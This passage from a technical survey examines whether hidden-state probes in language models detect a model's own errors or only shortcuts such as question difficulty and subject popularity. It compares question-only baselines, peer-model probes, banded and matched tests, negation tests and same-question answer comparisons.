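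The hidden states and the text features help with partly different questions, so comparing their scores separately would have been misleading. The hidden states alone do worse than the text features by 0.02 bits, which could wrongly suggest that they add nothing. Hewitt and colleagues found a real case of this problem in the language model RoBERTa. Subtracting a baseline's score made information about parts of speech seem to fade in the later layers. Adding the hidden states to the baseline showed that only the part already available from the word itself had faded.

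The 74 percent figure depends on putting the text first. In this example, 0.171 + 0.151 − 0.231 = 0.091 bits are available from either input, and the calculation counts all of them toward the text. If the hidden states came first, their share would be 65 percent. Putting the text first is right for testing whether a probe goes beyond what an outsider could know, but the resulting figure does not mean that 74 percent of what a probe on the hidden states reads is a shortcut.

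The added 0.06 bits also depend on the choice of text features and predictors. A linear predictor given word counts may be unable to work out difficulty from the words, while the hidden state may contain difficulty in a form that a linear predictor can use. The gain from adding the hidden state would then include information that was already available from the text. A fine-tuned text model might cut the loss from 0.80 to 0.76, leaving less for the hidden states to add. B should therefore come from the strongest text baseline available, for instance by including that baseline's predicted probability as a feature. Even then, any remaining gain may not be specific to the tested model, since another model's hidden states could provide the same bits.

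Like the Brier score, this measure depends on calibration. Giving a probability of 0.9 to the outcome that occurs produces a loss of 0.15 bits, but giving 0.9 to the other outcome produces a loss of 3.3 bits, so researchers should recalibrate both predictors on separate questions. When thousands of noisy hidden-state values are added to a few text features, the combined predictor may do worse than the text features alone, which would make the estimate negative. Separate penalties on the two groups of weights make that less likely by making it easier to ignore uninformative hidden states.

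### The Approximate Question-side Effect

Seo and colleagues, whose results on topics and answer types came up earlier, built their method around a question-only baseline. They call its score the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE) and calculate it as follows.

1. They put a dataset's questions to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and graded the answers.
2. They recorded LLaMA's hidden state at the point where the answer begins and trained a small neural network to predict the grade from it, choosing the layer on validation questions.
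3. They gave the same questions to Sentence-BERT, the small text model from the earlier ParaRel comparison, and trained a second network of the same design to predict LLaMA's grades from its embeddings. The AUROC of this network is the AQE.
4. They subtracted the AQE from the probe's AUROC and interpreted the remainder as the model's awareness of its own knowledge.

The AQE was 0.83 on ParaRel and between 0.67 and 0.70 on five other datasets. For the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the AQE on ParaRel was 0.86, and the probe reached 0.90. A small text model without access to LLaMA's hidden states can thus come close to the probe's score on that dataset. If a paper reports a probe's AUROC of 0.80 on such data without a question-only baseline, readers can't tell how much of that score comes from the question.

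The remainder is harder to interpret because AUROCs are not additive, and subtracting one from another has the weakness that Hewitt's team identified. A probe could have the same AUROC as the baseline but detect different errors, so the difference would be zero even though the hidden states add something. Training a third network on both inputs would fix this, but Seo and colleagues do not report one.

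The remainder can also be too large. The method assumes that Sentence-BERT encodes the question's general properties about as well as LLaMA does, but has too little knowledge to predict what LLaMA knows. Such a small text model hardly encodes popularity, however, so the method counts any information about popularity in LLaMA's hidden states as self-awareness. Seo's team, like the others that compared probes with embeddings, kept the text model frozen. Fine-tuning it might also make the remainder smaller.

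Changing the topics also has no consistent effect on the remainder. It grew on ParaRel's new domains but shrank from 0.15 to 0.07 on Explain, a dataset of requests to describe a person, place or work.

### Confidence in a one-word answer

Seo and colleagues also propose a predictor that should depend less on the question. They instruct the model to answer in only one word, then average the probabilities of the most likely candidates for the first token. They use the training data to choose how many candidates to include, up to 30. Without the instruction, a model may begin by repeating the subject's name or with a word like "The", and the probability of such a token reveals little about whether the model knows the fact.

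On ParaRel, the AUROCs for the smaller LLaMA model were:

| Predictor | Domains seen in training | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Confidence, ordinary prompt | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Confidence, one-word prompt | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Probe plus one-word confidence | 0.89 | 0.76 |

The one-word instruction did not help on familiar domains, but on new ones it raised the confidence score's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.73, slightly above the probe's. Adding it to the probe gave the best result.

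A single number can carry information about a question's difficulty or popularity. The predictor described earlier, which gives 0.9 to easy questions and 0.3 to hard ones, produces only one number per question. Seo's team are therefore not quite right to argue that a single number can hold too little information about the question and so must mostly reflect the model. A better explanation for the stable score is that the method has almost nothing to fit, so it cannot memorise each domain's error rate and then do worse when the domains change. The number may still be lower for obscure names, and comparing it with page views or corpus counts on the new domains would test that.

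The method also works less well for long answers. On Explain, one-word confidence had an AUROC of about 0.62 on both familiar and new topics, whereas the probe scored 0.85 on familiar topics and 0.69 on new ones.

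## Comparing a model's own states with another model's

A probe may outperform a text baseline only because the baseline's small text model encodes too few facts about the world. A second language model, similar in size to the tested model, avoids this problem because its training text covers most of the same novelists and film directors. If a probe on the second model's hidden states predicts the tested model's errors as well as a probe on the tested model's own states, the success of the tested model's probe is no evidence of a signal specific to that model.

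### Two models, one set of grades

The comparison trains correctness probes in the usual way but adds a second model, the peer. Both models process the same text, and the researcher records a hidden state from each at the same point. An own-state probe learns to predict the tested model's grades from that model's hidden states, and a peer-state probe learns to predict the same grades from the peer's hidden states. The peer's answers are not used in training.

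The researcher has to train the peer-state probe from scratch, because the numbers in two models' hidden states have no common meaning. *CHORD* (2026) trained three kinds of detector on each of three models with about eight billion parameters each, then applied them unchanged to the other models' hidden states, where the AUROC fell close to chance. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) did slightly better across 91 pairs of models, with a transferred probe that was 66 percent accurate, against 62.9 percent for always predicting the more common grade. Poor transfer shows that two models arrange their information differently, but the peer may still have it.

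A peer model is a stricter control than a sentence embedding because its hidden states also reflect how familiar a name is and how hard a problem is for a language model. Ashuach and colleagues used both controls. On factual questions, probes on a model's own states slightly outperformed an embedding model with eight billion parameters, but for two of the three models tested, they had no real lead over the best peer.

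If a probe on the peer's hidden states predicts a model's correctness as well as a probe on the model's own hidden states, both sets of states may reflect only properties of the question. Alternatively, each model's hidden states may carry a signal of that model's own chance of success, and the peer's signal works as a substitute because the two models tend to succeed on the same questions.

### Two models trained on different text

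An early version of this test appears in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The team trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and calculated the share that were correct. They added an extra output to the model, read it at the last token of the question, and fine-tuned the whole model to predict that share. Because fine-tuning changes the hidden states, P(IK) is a more flexible predictor than a probe on a frozen model. P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new TriviaQA questions for a model with 52 billion parameters.

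P(IK) depends on the rest of the prompt as well as on how famous a name is. It was 18 percent for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78 percent. But any competent reader of the prompt would also have raised their estimate.

To separate self-knowledge from question difficulty, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture. One was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset. The other was trained on one pass through the same dataset, mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. On the TriviaQA test set, 650 questions were answered correctly only by A and 826 only by B. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. B's average was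 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right.

These gaps of 5 to 7 points are in the expected direction, but each predictor learned from its own model's grades. B's predictor could therefore have learned which topics B is good at, while A's predictor had no access to B's grades.

A second experiment removed this difference by training both models on the same grades. The AUROCs were:

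| Model that was fine-tuned | Predicting A's correctness | Predicting B's correctness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

Model B predicted its own correctness better than model A predicted B's, but A had no advantage over B in predicting A's correctness. This may be because B is the better predictor in general, which would hide a small advantage for A on its own answers. Averaging over both models cancels any such difference. The average AUROC is 0.868 when a model predicts its own correctness and 0.855 when it predicts the other's, an advantage of 0.013 for self-prediction. The results were similar on just the questions where the models differed.

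### Predicting another model's errors

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues argue against self-knowledge in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024). They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 and Mistral models on about 20,000 graded answers with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. The resulting predictors read both the question and the proposed answer. Mistral 7B predicted the correctness of LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B itself did.

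This is good evidence that another model can predict whether LLaMA-2's answers are correct, but weaker evidence that LLaMA-2 has no signal of its own, because Mistral may be able to answer more of the questions correctly. Kapoor and colleagues tested how much the answer mattered by replacing the answers in the training data with incorrect ones while keeping the original grades. The predictor could then learn only which questions tend to produce errors. It did much worse than one trained on the real answers, but about as well as a probe on frozen hidden states.

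In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison with and without showing the predictor the answer. Their main dataset was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, which the models answered in free text. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness. In their headline result, Llama predicted its own correctness from the question alone with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 percent. However, Llama gets about 78 percent of MMLU questions right, so labelling every answer correct would do as well as either model's predictions.

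The AUROCs in the paper's appendix are more informative. The table below averages them over both models in each pair, in the same way as for A and B:

| Pair of models | Predictor reads | Predicting itself | Predicting the other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, 12B | question | 0.868 | 0.855 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | question | 0.755 | 0.743 | +0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | question | 0.729 | 0.720 | +0.009 |
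| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | question | 0.738 | 0.733 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | question and answer | 0.813 | 0.830 | −0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | question and answer | 0.783 | 0.797 | −0.014 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special information about their own correctness. Given only the question, models in all four pairs were on average slightly better at predicting their own correctness, which fits "little" better than "no". No single difference is convincing, because an AUROC from a test set of about 3,500 questions has a standard error of roughly 0.01. The pairs also aren't independent, because some models appear in more than one.

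When the predictor also saw the answer, the other model had the advantage. This is probably because a model's wrong answers tend to be ones its training made plausible, while another model has partly different knowledge and can serve as a check. The same pair of models can therefore appear to have slight self-knowledge or none, depending on what the predictor sees.

Another model can also use written reasoning to predict correctness. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a fine-tuned language model that read the first 48 tokens of another model's reasoning predicted correctness across questions about as well as a probe on the reasoning model's hidden states.

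### Model size and probe tuning

A probe on a larger model can beat one on the tested model's own hidden states simply because the larger model represents questions and facts better. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, trained detectors on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters and tested each detector on TriviaQA answers from all three. The detector on the largest model did best on most sets of answers, whichever model had written them. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) also found that probes on larger models did better on every model's text.

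Mrykhin and Malykh found that each of their detectors generally did best on answers from its own model, and they take this as a sign that model-specific patterns help. But they trained each detector only on its own model's answers, so it may just have learned that model's style and usual mistakes. Training both probes on the tested model's grades avoids this problem.

*Real-Time Detection* found that errors in smaller models' text were easier to detect, and Kadavath's team found the same when models judged short answers. A peer will therefore tend to score lower on a strong model's answers than on a weak one's, regardless of self-knowledge, so the fair comparison is between two predictors of the same model's correctness. Testing each pair in both directions, as in the table above, also removes any general advantage of the larger model.

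Tuning can have a larger effect than the choice of model. Mrykhin and Malykh's method inserts a few trainable vectors into the model's input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. On TriviaQA, it raised AUROC from 0.755 with an ordinary linear probe to 0.868 for Qwen3-32B, but only from 0.766 to 0.793 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. A researcher who used only the ordinary probe might conclude that model size does not matter. If only the own-state probe is tuned this way, the difference between it and the peer-state probe could be several times any plausible effect of self-knowledge. Both probes need the same amount of tuning, as in comparisons with text baselines.

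Some papers on outside detectors do not compare them with detectors that use the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detects unsupported claims from the hidden states of an observer model that did not write the text. This shows that detection can work without the writing model's states, but not how much accuracy they would have added.

### Why a peer predicts so well

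If two models each answered 60 percent of questions correctly and their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 36 percent of questions and both wrong on 16 percent, so their grades would match on 52 percent. The grades of the three models Ashuach's team compared matched on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics problems.

Kim, Garg and colleagues show in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that models often choose the same wrong answers, as well as finding the same questions hard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered incorrectly and measured how often both had picked the same wrong option. Across 71 models on a leaderboard with four options per question, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if models chose among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, where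 most questions had ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Shared training text is a likely cause, although some wrong options may be more plausible than others. As models improve, this control therefore becomes harder to interpret, because a peer's chance of success better predicts the tested model's.

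A peer can also be nearly a copy of the tested model. On the first leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. If a researcher used one as the peer for the other, the tested model's own states would almost certainly show no advantage over the peer's, even if they contained a strong signal of error. Comparing the models' wrong answers before choosing a peer would reveal such a case.

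In another of Xiao's experiments, training on other models' graded answers helped predict a model's own correctness. A Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on the graded answers of eight models predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record. The eight-model predictor was trained on eight times as many graded answers, which may account for much of its lead. But the extra answers came from other models, and they would not have helped if each model's errors were peculiar to it. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, removing the answering model's name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

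Moran and Whiting find a similar pattern in what models report about themselves. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), they asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks. For seven combinations of model and benchmark, they compared the model's own confidence, averaged over 20 attempts, with the average confidence of all the models. The group average predicted the model's correctness better in six cases and almost as well in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD questions asked without their passages, the AUROC was 0.75 using the group average and 0.62 using the model's own confidence.

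When one model was confident and the other was not, the confident model did better slightly more often than chance. Between models of equal accuracy, this advantage disappeared on every benchmark except one in mathematics, where reasoning models were often solving the problem before reporting their confidence. These results concern stated confidence, and a hidden state could contain a signal that stated confidence does not reflect.

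### How agreement hides an advantage

When two models usually succeed and fail on the same questions, most questions in a test set cannot distinguish an own-state signal from a peer-state signal. Suppose, as an invented example, that two models' grades match on 85 percent of 2,000 questions, and that the own-state and peer-state probes are both 80 percent accurate on these. On the other 15 percent, the own-state probe is 65 percent accurate and the peer-state probe is 45 percent accurate. Across all 2,000 questions, this 20-point gap shrinks to 3 points.

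| Questions | Number | Own-state probe correct | Peer-state probe correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' grades match | 1,700 | 1,360 (80%) | 1,360 (80%) |
| Models' grades differ | 300 | 195 (65%) | 135 (45%) |
| All | 2,000 | 1,555 (77.75%) | 1,495 (74.75%) |

When the disagreement subset is 15 percent of the questions, a 20-point gap on it becomes a 3-point gap overall, which could easily be missed in a small study. If the two probes also gave different predictions on 15 percent of all questions, the standard error of the overall gap would be about 1.7 points with 500 test questions and 0.9 points with 2,000.

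Ashuach and colleagues looked for such a hidden advantage in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using each in turn as the tested model and as a peer. They gave the probes the hidden state at the last token of the question. They trained the probes on all questions but also tested them separately on the disagreement subset. Training on that subset would have spoiled the comparison, because the peer is right on those questions exactly when the tested model is wrong. A probe on the peer's states could have learned to detect when the peer was right and predict the opposite for the tested model.

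The own-state advantage of around 5 percent on factual questions, mentioned earlier, is a share of the gap between the best peer's AUROC and a perfect score. The advantage in AUROC itself is smaller. When the team added Qwen-3-32B as both a tested model and a peer, the average gain over all layers was 0.015 to 0.034 on TriviaQA disagreements and 0.015 to 0.025 on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions. All of these gains were statistically significant, but on Mintaka only Llama's gain was significant.

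The probes did poorly on these questions. The paper's figures for the gain and the share of the distance closed imply that, at the best layer, the own-state probes of the three smaller models had AUROCs of only about 0.53 to 0.59 on factual disagreements, while the best peers had about 0.48 to 0.55. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the own-state probe's AUROC was about 0.78 on the full test set and 0.56 on the disagreements. Most of what makes the probe useful is therefore also available from another model's states, although a small model-specific signal does seem to remain.

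Two further results help explain the probes' success. The own-state advantage was absent in the early layers and became reliable between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, which would fit a signal that arises as the model recalls facts. The team also trained new probes on the tested model's hidden states when it was given only the names and nouns from each question. On the three factual datasets, these probes kept between 54 and 75 percent of the original probes' margin over chance, so much of the signal comes from what the question is about.

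MATH provides better evidence than GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, that own-state probes have no advantage in mathematics. Each pair of models disagreed on 2,500 to 3,000 MATH problems, and the AUROCs of own-state and peer probes never differed by more than about 0.01. On GSM1K, peer probes scored 0.09 to 0.145 higher than the smaller models' own-state probes at the best layer. But those disagreement subsets had only 142 to 216 problems, and with 142 problems an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05. Comparing with the best of several peers also favours the peers, because the highest score is partly luck.

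Ashuach and colleagues infer that mathematical difficulty depends on the structure of the problem and is visible to any model. The timing of the test may also matter. A model often answers a factual question within a few words of the point where the probe reads its hidden state, but in these experiments it could write up to 2,048 tokens of working on a mathematics problem after that point. A hidden state recorded before the working began may contain no trace of a slip made partway through. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a model's hidden states register a mathematical error after the model makes it.

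### What selecting disagreements changes

Choosing questions by their grades affects the two probes differently. A peer-state probe trained on all questions can learn that signs of the peer's success predict the tested model's success, which is usually true. But on the disagreement subset, the tested model fails whenever the peer succeeds. This explains how the peer-state probe in the example could be only 45 percent accurate. If the tested model is right on half of those 300 questions, guessing would give 50 percent, so this reversal accounts for 5 points of the 20-point gap.

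Ashuach's team consider the objection that the questions on which the models disagree are just unusual. They reply that both probes should then lose accuracy equally, whereas the peer-state probes lost more. Peer-state probes would lose more anyway, for the reason just given, so the size of the gap overstates how well the tested model's hidden states predict its errors. Still, a peer-state probe that falls below chance must be using something that distinguishes the peer from the tested model, which suggests that hidden states carry some model-specific information.

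Grading errors are also concentrated in the disagreement subset. Suppose two models truly agree on 85 percent of questions, and the grader gets 5 percent of each model's answers wrong, independently. It misgrades exactly one of the two answers on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5 percent of questions. Apparent disagreements make up 21.7 percent of all questions, and more than a third of these disagreements are really agreements. Random errors like these pull both AUROCs towards 0.5, as in Santilli's formula.

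Errors that depend on how a model phrases its answers are more serious, because they can create an own-state advantage. Ashuach and colleagues limited factual answers to 32 tokens and counted an answer as right if it contained an accepted name. A refusal would count as wrong, as would an answer with an introduction so long that it was cut off before the name. The tested model's hidden state at the end of the question may well indicate how its reply will begin, and a peer's hidden state is less likely to. Some of the small factual advantage could come from this. Repeating the test without refusals and cut-off answers, and with a second grader, would show how much.

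The choice of peer determines which questions are in the subset. If the peer is much weaker, the tested model is right on most of the questions where the two disagree, and AUROC is noisy with so few wrong answers. Peers of similar accuracy give a more balanced subset, and using several of them shows whether the result depends on one unusual model.

Removing easy and hard questions can also weaken a correlation by narrowing the range of difficulty. Moran and Whiting correlated a measure of the models' shared confidence with a measure of their shared performance. On SQuAD, the correlation was 0.59 for all questions and 0.23 after they removed those on which nearly all the models succeeded or failed, or were nearly all confident or unconfident. They conclude that confidence tracks performance mainly on questions where models agree. We should expect some drop even if confidence were equally informative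 on all questions, just as height predicts success at basketball less well among professionals than in the general population.

A system that flags wrong answers cannot use the disagreement subset, because nobody knows which questions belong to it until someone has graded both models' answers. The 3-point gap in the example is therefore the relevant one for that purpose. To test for a model-specific signal without selecting questions by their outcome, a researcher can again use conditional V-information, with the peer's hidden states as the baseline and the tested model's hidden states as the addition. Each probe's AUROC on the disagreements is still worth reporting, so that readers can tell whether the own-state probe did well or the peer-state probe did badly.

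## Holding the shortcut constant

A researcher can also keep the probe unchanged and change the test so that the suspected shortcut no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. They can score the probe within bands of popularity or difficulty, match right and wrong cases on measured features, or compare right and wrong answers to the same question.

### Scoring within bands

To score within bands, the researcher sorts the test questions, for instance by the page views of their subjects, and compares right and wrong answers only when they come from the same band:

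AUROC within bands = credit from same-band pairs / number of same-band pairs

As in the earlier example with two topics, a probe that could detect only the band would tie on every pair and score 0.5.

This works only if the shortcut hardly varies inside a band. Suppose questions are split into four equal groups, from the most to the least famous subjects, and a model answers 90, 70, 50 and 30 percent correctly in those groups, in that order. Suppose also that a probe reads only which group a question is in.

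| Comparison | AUROC of a probe that reads only fame |
|---|---|
| All questions together | 0.76 |
| Two bands, each combining two neighbouring groups | 0.63 |
| Four bands | 0.50 |

With two bands, the shortcut keeps almost half of its advantage over chance. Real page views vary within every band, so page views alone are worth scoring in the same way. If they still score above 0.5, the bands are too wide.

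Narrow bands can contain too few cases. In Cheang's data, LLaMA-3-8B answered correctly for only 5 percent of the least popular subjects. With 100 such questions, 5 answers would be right, and an AUROC near chance would have a standard error of 0.13, compared with 0.06 if half were right. Banding by several features at once leaves even fewer cases in each group. Five bands each for popularity, difficulty and answer length produce 125 groups.

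Restricting the test to one band can remove more than the shortcut. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* notes that testing only on older facts also removes the refusals. A lower score could then come from losing the shortcut or from losing the refusals, which are the easiest failures to recognise.

### Matching right and wrong cases

In matching, the researcher pairs each wrong answer with a right answer to another question with the same relation, similar page views and about the same length, and drops the cases that have no partner. An easy check is that a classifier given only the matched features should score about 0.5 on the remaining cases.

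Matching does not control for features that nobody measured. Matching on page views, for example, would not help with logic problems. When Villuri and colleagues applied predictors outside their training data, a baseline of four difficulty features, including the number of premises and prompt length, beat every probe of hidden states recorded before the answer. A matched comparison on such problems would have to balance all four features.

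*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) pairs 50 questions about invented things with 50 about real ones, using the same four themes for both. A probe therefore can't use the theme to identify the invented ones, but it can still use the name, because a country called Norlandia obviously doesn't exist. The paper also has a harder set, which adds made-up facts that sound more plausible, such as a Treaty of Valmora.

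Matching, like selecting a disagreement subset, also fills the sample with unusual cases. To balance popularity, the researcher needs right answers about obscure people, and many of these may be lucky guesses or grading errors. Suppose a model is right on 50 of 1,000 such questions, and the grader wrongly accepts 2 percent of the 950 wrong answers. That adds 19 wrong answers to the 50 right ones, so 28 percent of the answers labelled right are wrong. A probe may do badly on matched cases partly because of these labelling errors.

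### Reversing the correlation with negation

A test can also reverse a shortcut instead of balancing it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's true/false classifier for LLaMA 30b and tested it on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Negation turns true statements into false ones and the reverse, but changes hardly any of the words. About half of the negated statements were true. With hidden states from the fourth-last layer, accuracy was:

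| Topic | Original statements | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Companies | 77% | 46% | 63% |

If the probe had ignored the word "not", it would have been right about a negated fact only when it was wrong about the original, about 18 percent of the time. Its actual accuracy of 37 percent lies between that and guessing, so its score still partly followed the statement without its negation. Extra training that included the original versions of the test statements and negated statements on the other topic helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann infer that the probes had learned something that coincides with truth in the training data. Their candidates include "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed".

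They also tested Contrast-Consistent Search, a method by Burns and colleagues that trains a probe without truth labels. The probe is trained on pairs of a statement and its negation to give scores that add up to 1 within each pair and are close to 0 or 1. Both statements have the same topic and nearly the same words, which rules out most shortcuts, but any difference that remains between matched cases can become a new one. Here, that difference was the word "not". On the last layer, the probe gave statements without a negation an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although only about half of each group were true. Its accuracy was 55 percent, and the lowest possible with this method is 50. The method includes a normalisation step meant to hide the grammatical form, but it did not prevent this.

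*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that the failure on negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, and repeats the test on Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. But it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation, and a probe can meet that standard while misclassifying many negated statements.

### Comparing answers to the same question

Comparing two answers to the same question controls for the question's subject, topic, difficulty and answer type, along with every other feature of the question, including those nobody has thought to measure. *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024) used an early version of this design, comparing a model's hidden states when the same question was paired with a correct answer and with a hallucinated one. Any difference between the states has to come from the answers, but it may reflect their length,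 their wording or the probability the model assigned them, as well as their correctness.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, based a definition of knowledge on this comparison. They say that a model knows a fact, relative to some method of scoring answers, to the extent that the method scores right answers above plausible wrong ones:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

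K is the AUROC for a single question, except that tied pairs get no credit. The overall score is the mean of K over questions, so each question counts equally. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every correct answer to the question scores higher than every incorrect one, and 0 otherwise.

Their internal score comes from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer. They compared it with three external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities:

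- the probability of generating the answer
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
- P(True), the probability that the model labels the answer correct when asked to judge it

If the probe's K is clearly higher than that of every external score, Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge.

They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, which they chose because the answers are hard to guess. Each model produced one answer by greedy decoding and 1,000 by random sampling, and a larger model graded the answers. For 64 percent of the questions, the reference answer was not among those generated, so they added it.

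They also used the same-question comparison to train the probe. Most of a model's right answers are to questions it knows, and most of its wrong answers are to questions it doesn't, so a probe trained on ordinary answers may learn only to detect whether the model knows the answer. To avoid this, the team trained on questions that the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled for the same question. They did not test whether the usual training would have done worse.

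The probe had the highest average K for every combination of the three models and four relations. It beat the best external score by an average of 40 percent in relative terms, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at checking an answer than at producing it. In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

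The practical gain was smaller. Averaged over the three models, the share of questions answered correctly was:

| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Most probable sample | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, reference answer added | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

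Choosing answers with the probe beat choosing them by probability by only 1.4 points. K improves whenever a right answer moves above another wrong one, but accuracy improves only when a right answer moves into first place. Also, neither method can choose a right answer that the model never sampled, which explains the jump when the team added the reference answer.

Difficulty and fame cannot explain the probe's lead in K, but features of the answers might. Gekhman and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about which company makes the Volvo B58 bus. Gemma usually answered BMW, which makes an engine called B58. The probe ranked both right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", above all four wrong ones, for a K of 1. K was 5/8 for P(True) and 3/8 for the generation probability. But a rule that prefers answers containing a word from the question would also have a K of 1 here.

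The training data may also contain a cue. Every right answer was the model's greedy answer and matched the reference exactly, while the wrong answers were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. The probe could have learned to favor likely answers or answers written in the dataset's style. Likelihood cannot be the whole explanation, because the probe outperformed the generation probability and sometimes gave the top rank to an answer the model had never given. Style is harder to rule out, because an added reference answer has the dataset's wording, while the other candidates have the model's. A text-only ranker trained and tested on the same pairs would show how much of the probe's performance such cues could explain, but the team compared the probe only with the model's own probabilities.

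*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows why that comparison matters. On its logic questions, a probe that read the first 48 tokens of reasoning scored the right answer higher in 74 percent of 73 same-question pairs. Token probabilities and question features reached 52 percent, but a classifier based on word counts in the same text reached 75 percent. In the 237 pairs mentioned earlier, the probe was right 76 percent of the time when the wrong answer stated its conclusion first and 52 percent of the time otherwise. The probe may have been detecting signs, also visible in the text, that the model was about to answer too soon. Its within-question result was weaker elsewhere, at 53 percent on GSM8K and 57 percent for a related model, neither distinguishable from chance.

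### Errors that look like recall

Cheang's study seems to point the other way from *Inside-Out*. Cheang and colleagues trained separate detectors for associated errors, which draw on what the model has learned about the subject, and unassociated errors, which resemble blind guesses. They trained each detector on 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers and tested it on 200 of each. The AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B were:

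| Score | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |

Page views alone come close to the probes on unassociated errors, so most of what the probes achieve there could come from familiarity. On associated errors, page views score about 0.5, so that column works almost like a test matched on popularity. The best probe still reached 0.69 there, and 0.63 for Mistral. Hidden states therefore contain some information about these errors that page views don't, but the signal is weak. Some of it may come from the type of question, because the dataset mixes questions about parents, spouses and dates of birth, and the model may do better on one type than another.

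These numbers are compatible with Gekhman's. Cheang's team compared answers to different questions, and their last token is the end of the prompt, just before the model names the answer. The hidden state there can reflect that the model is recalling something about Barack Obama without yet containing a city to check. Gekhman's team applied their probe to the hidden state after a specific answer and compared that answer with others to the same question. A model might recall the wrong answer and still distinguish it from the right one when given both. The advantage of P(True) over the generation probability fits that explanation.

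The broader conclusions are harder to reconcile. If hidden states mainly reflect recall and not truth, a probe should often fail to rank the right answer above a wrong one that is strongly associated with the subject. Gekhman's averages do not test this, because they combine all wrong answers, and many of the 1,000 samples are probably guesses that are easy to rank low. The Volvo question involves a strong association, but also a word cue. Both teams asked versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B about people's spouses, so K could fairly easily be computed using only the wrong answers that count as associated. If the probe still clearly beat a text-only ranker, Cheang's conclusion would be too strong.

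The link between associated errors and popularity is also uncertain. Cheang's team found far more of these errors among popular subjects. *DECK* (2026), which classifies errors by the model's consistency and confidence, found that entrenched errors were the most common type among popular PopQA subjects for all three models it tested. Confabulation was the most common type among rare subjects. But the popular group had only 45 cases, and it differed clearly from the group of middling popularity only for Llama-3-8B. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) used popularity to predict which PopQA errors belonged to its hard-to-detect group and got an AUROC of 0.41, so popularity does not explain why those errors were hard to detect. Scoring by popularity band is a useful control, but it cannot replace examining the kinds of error within each band.

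### Errors on questions the model can answer

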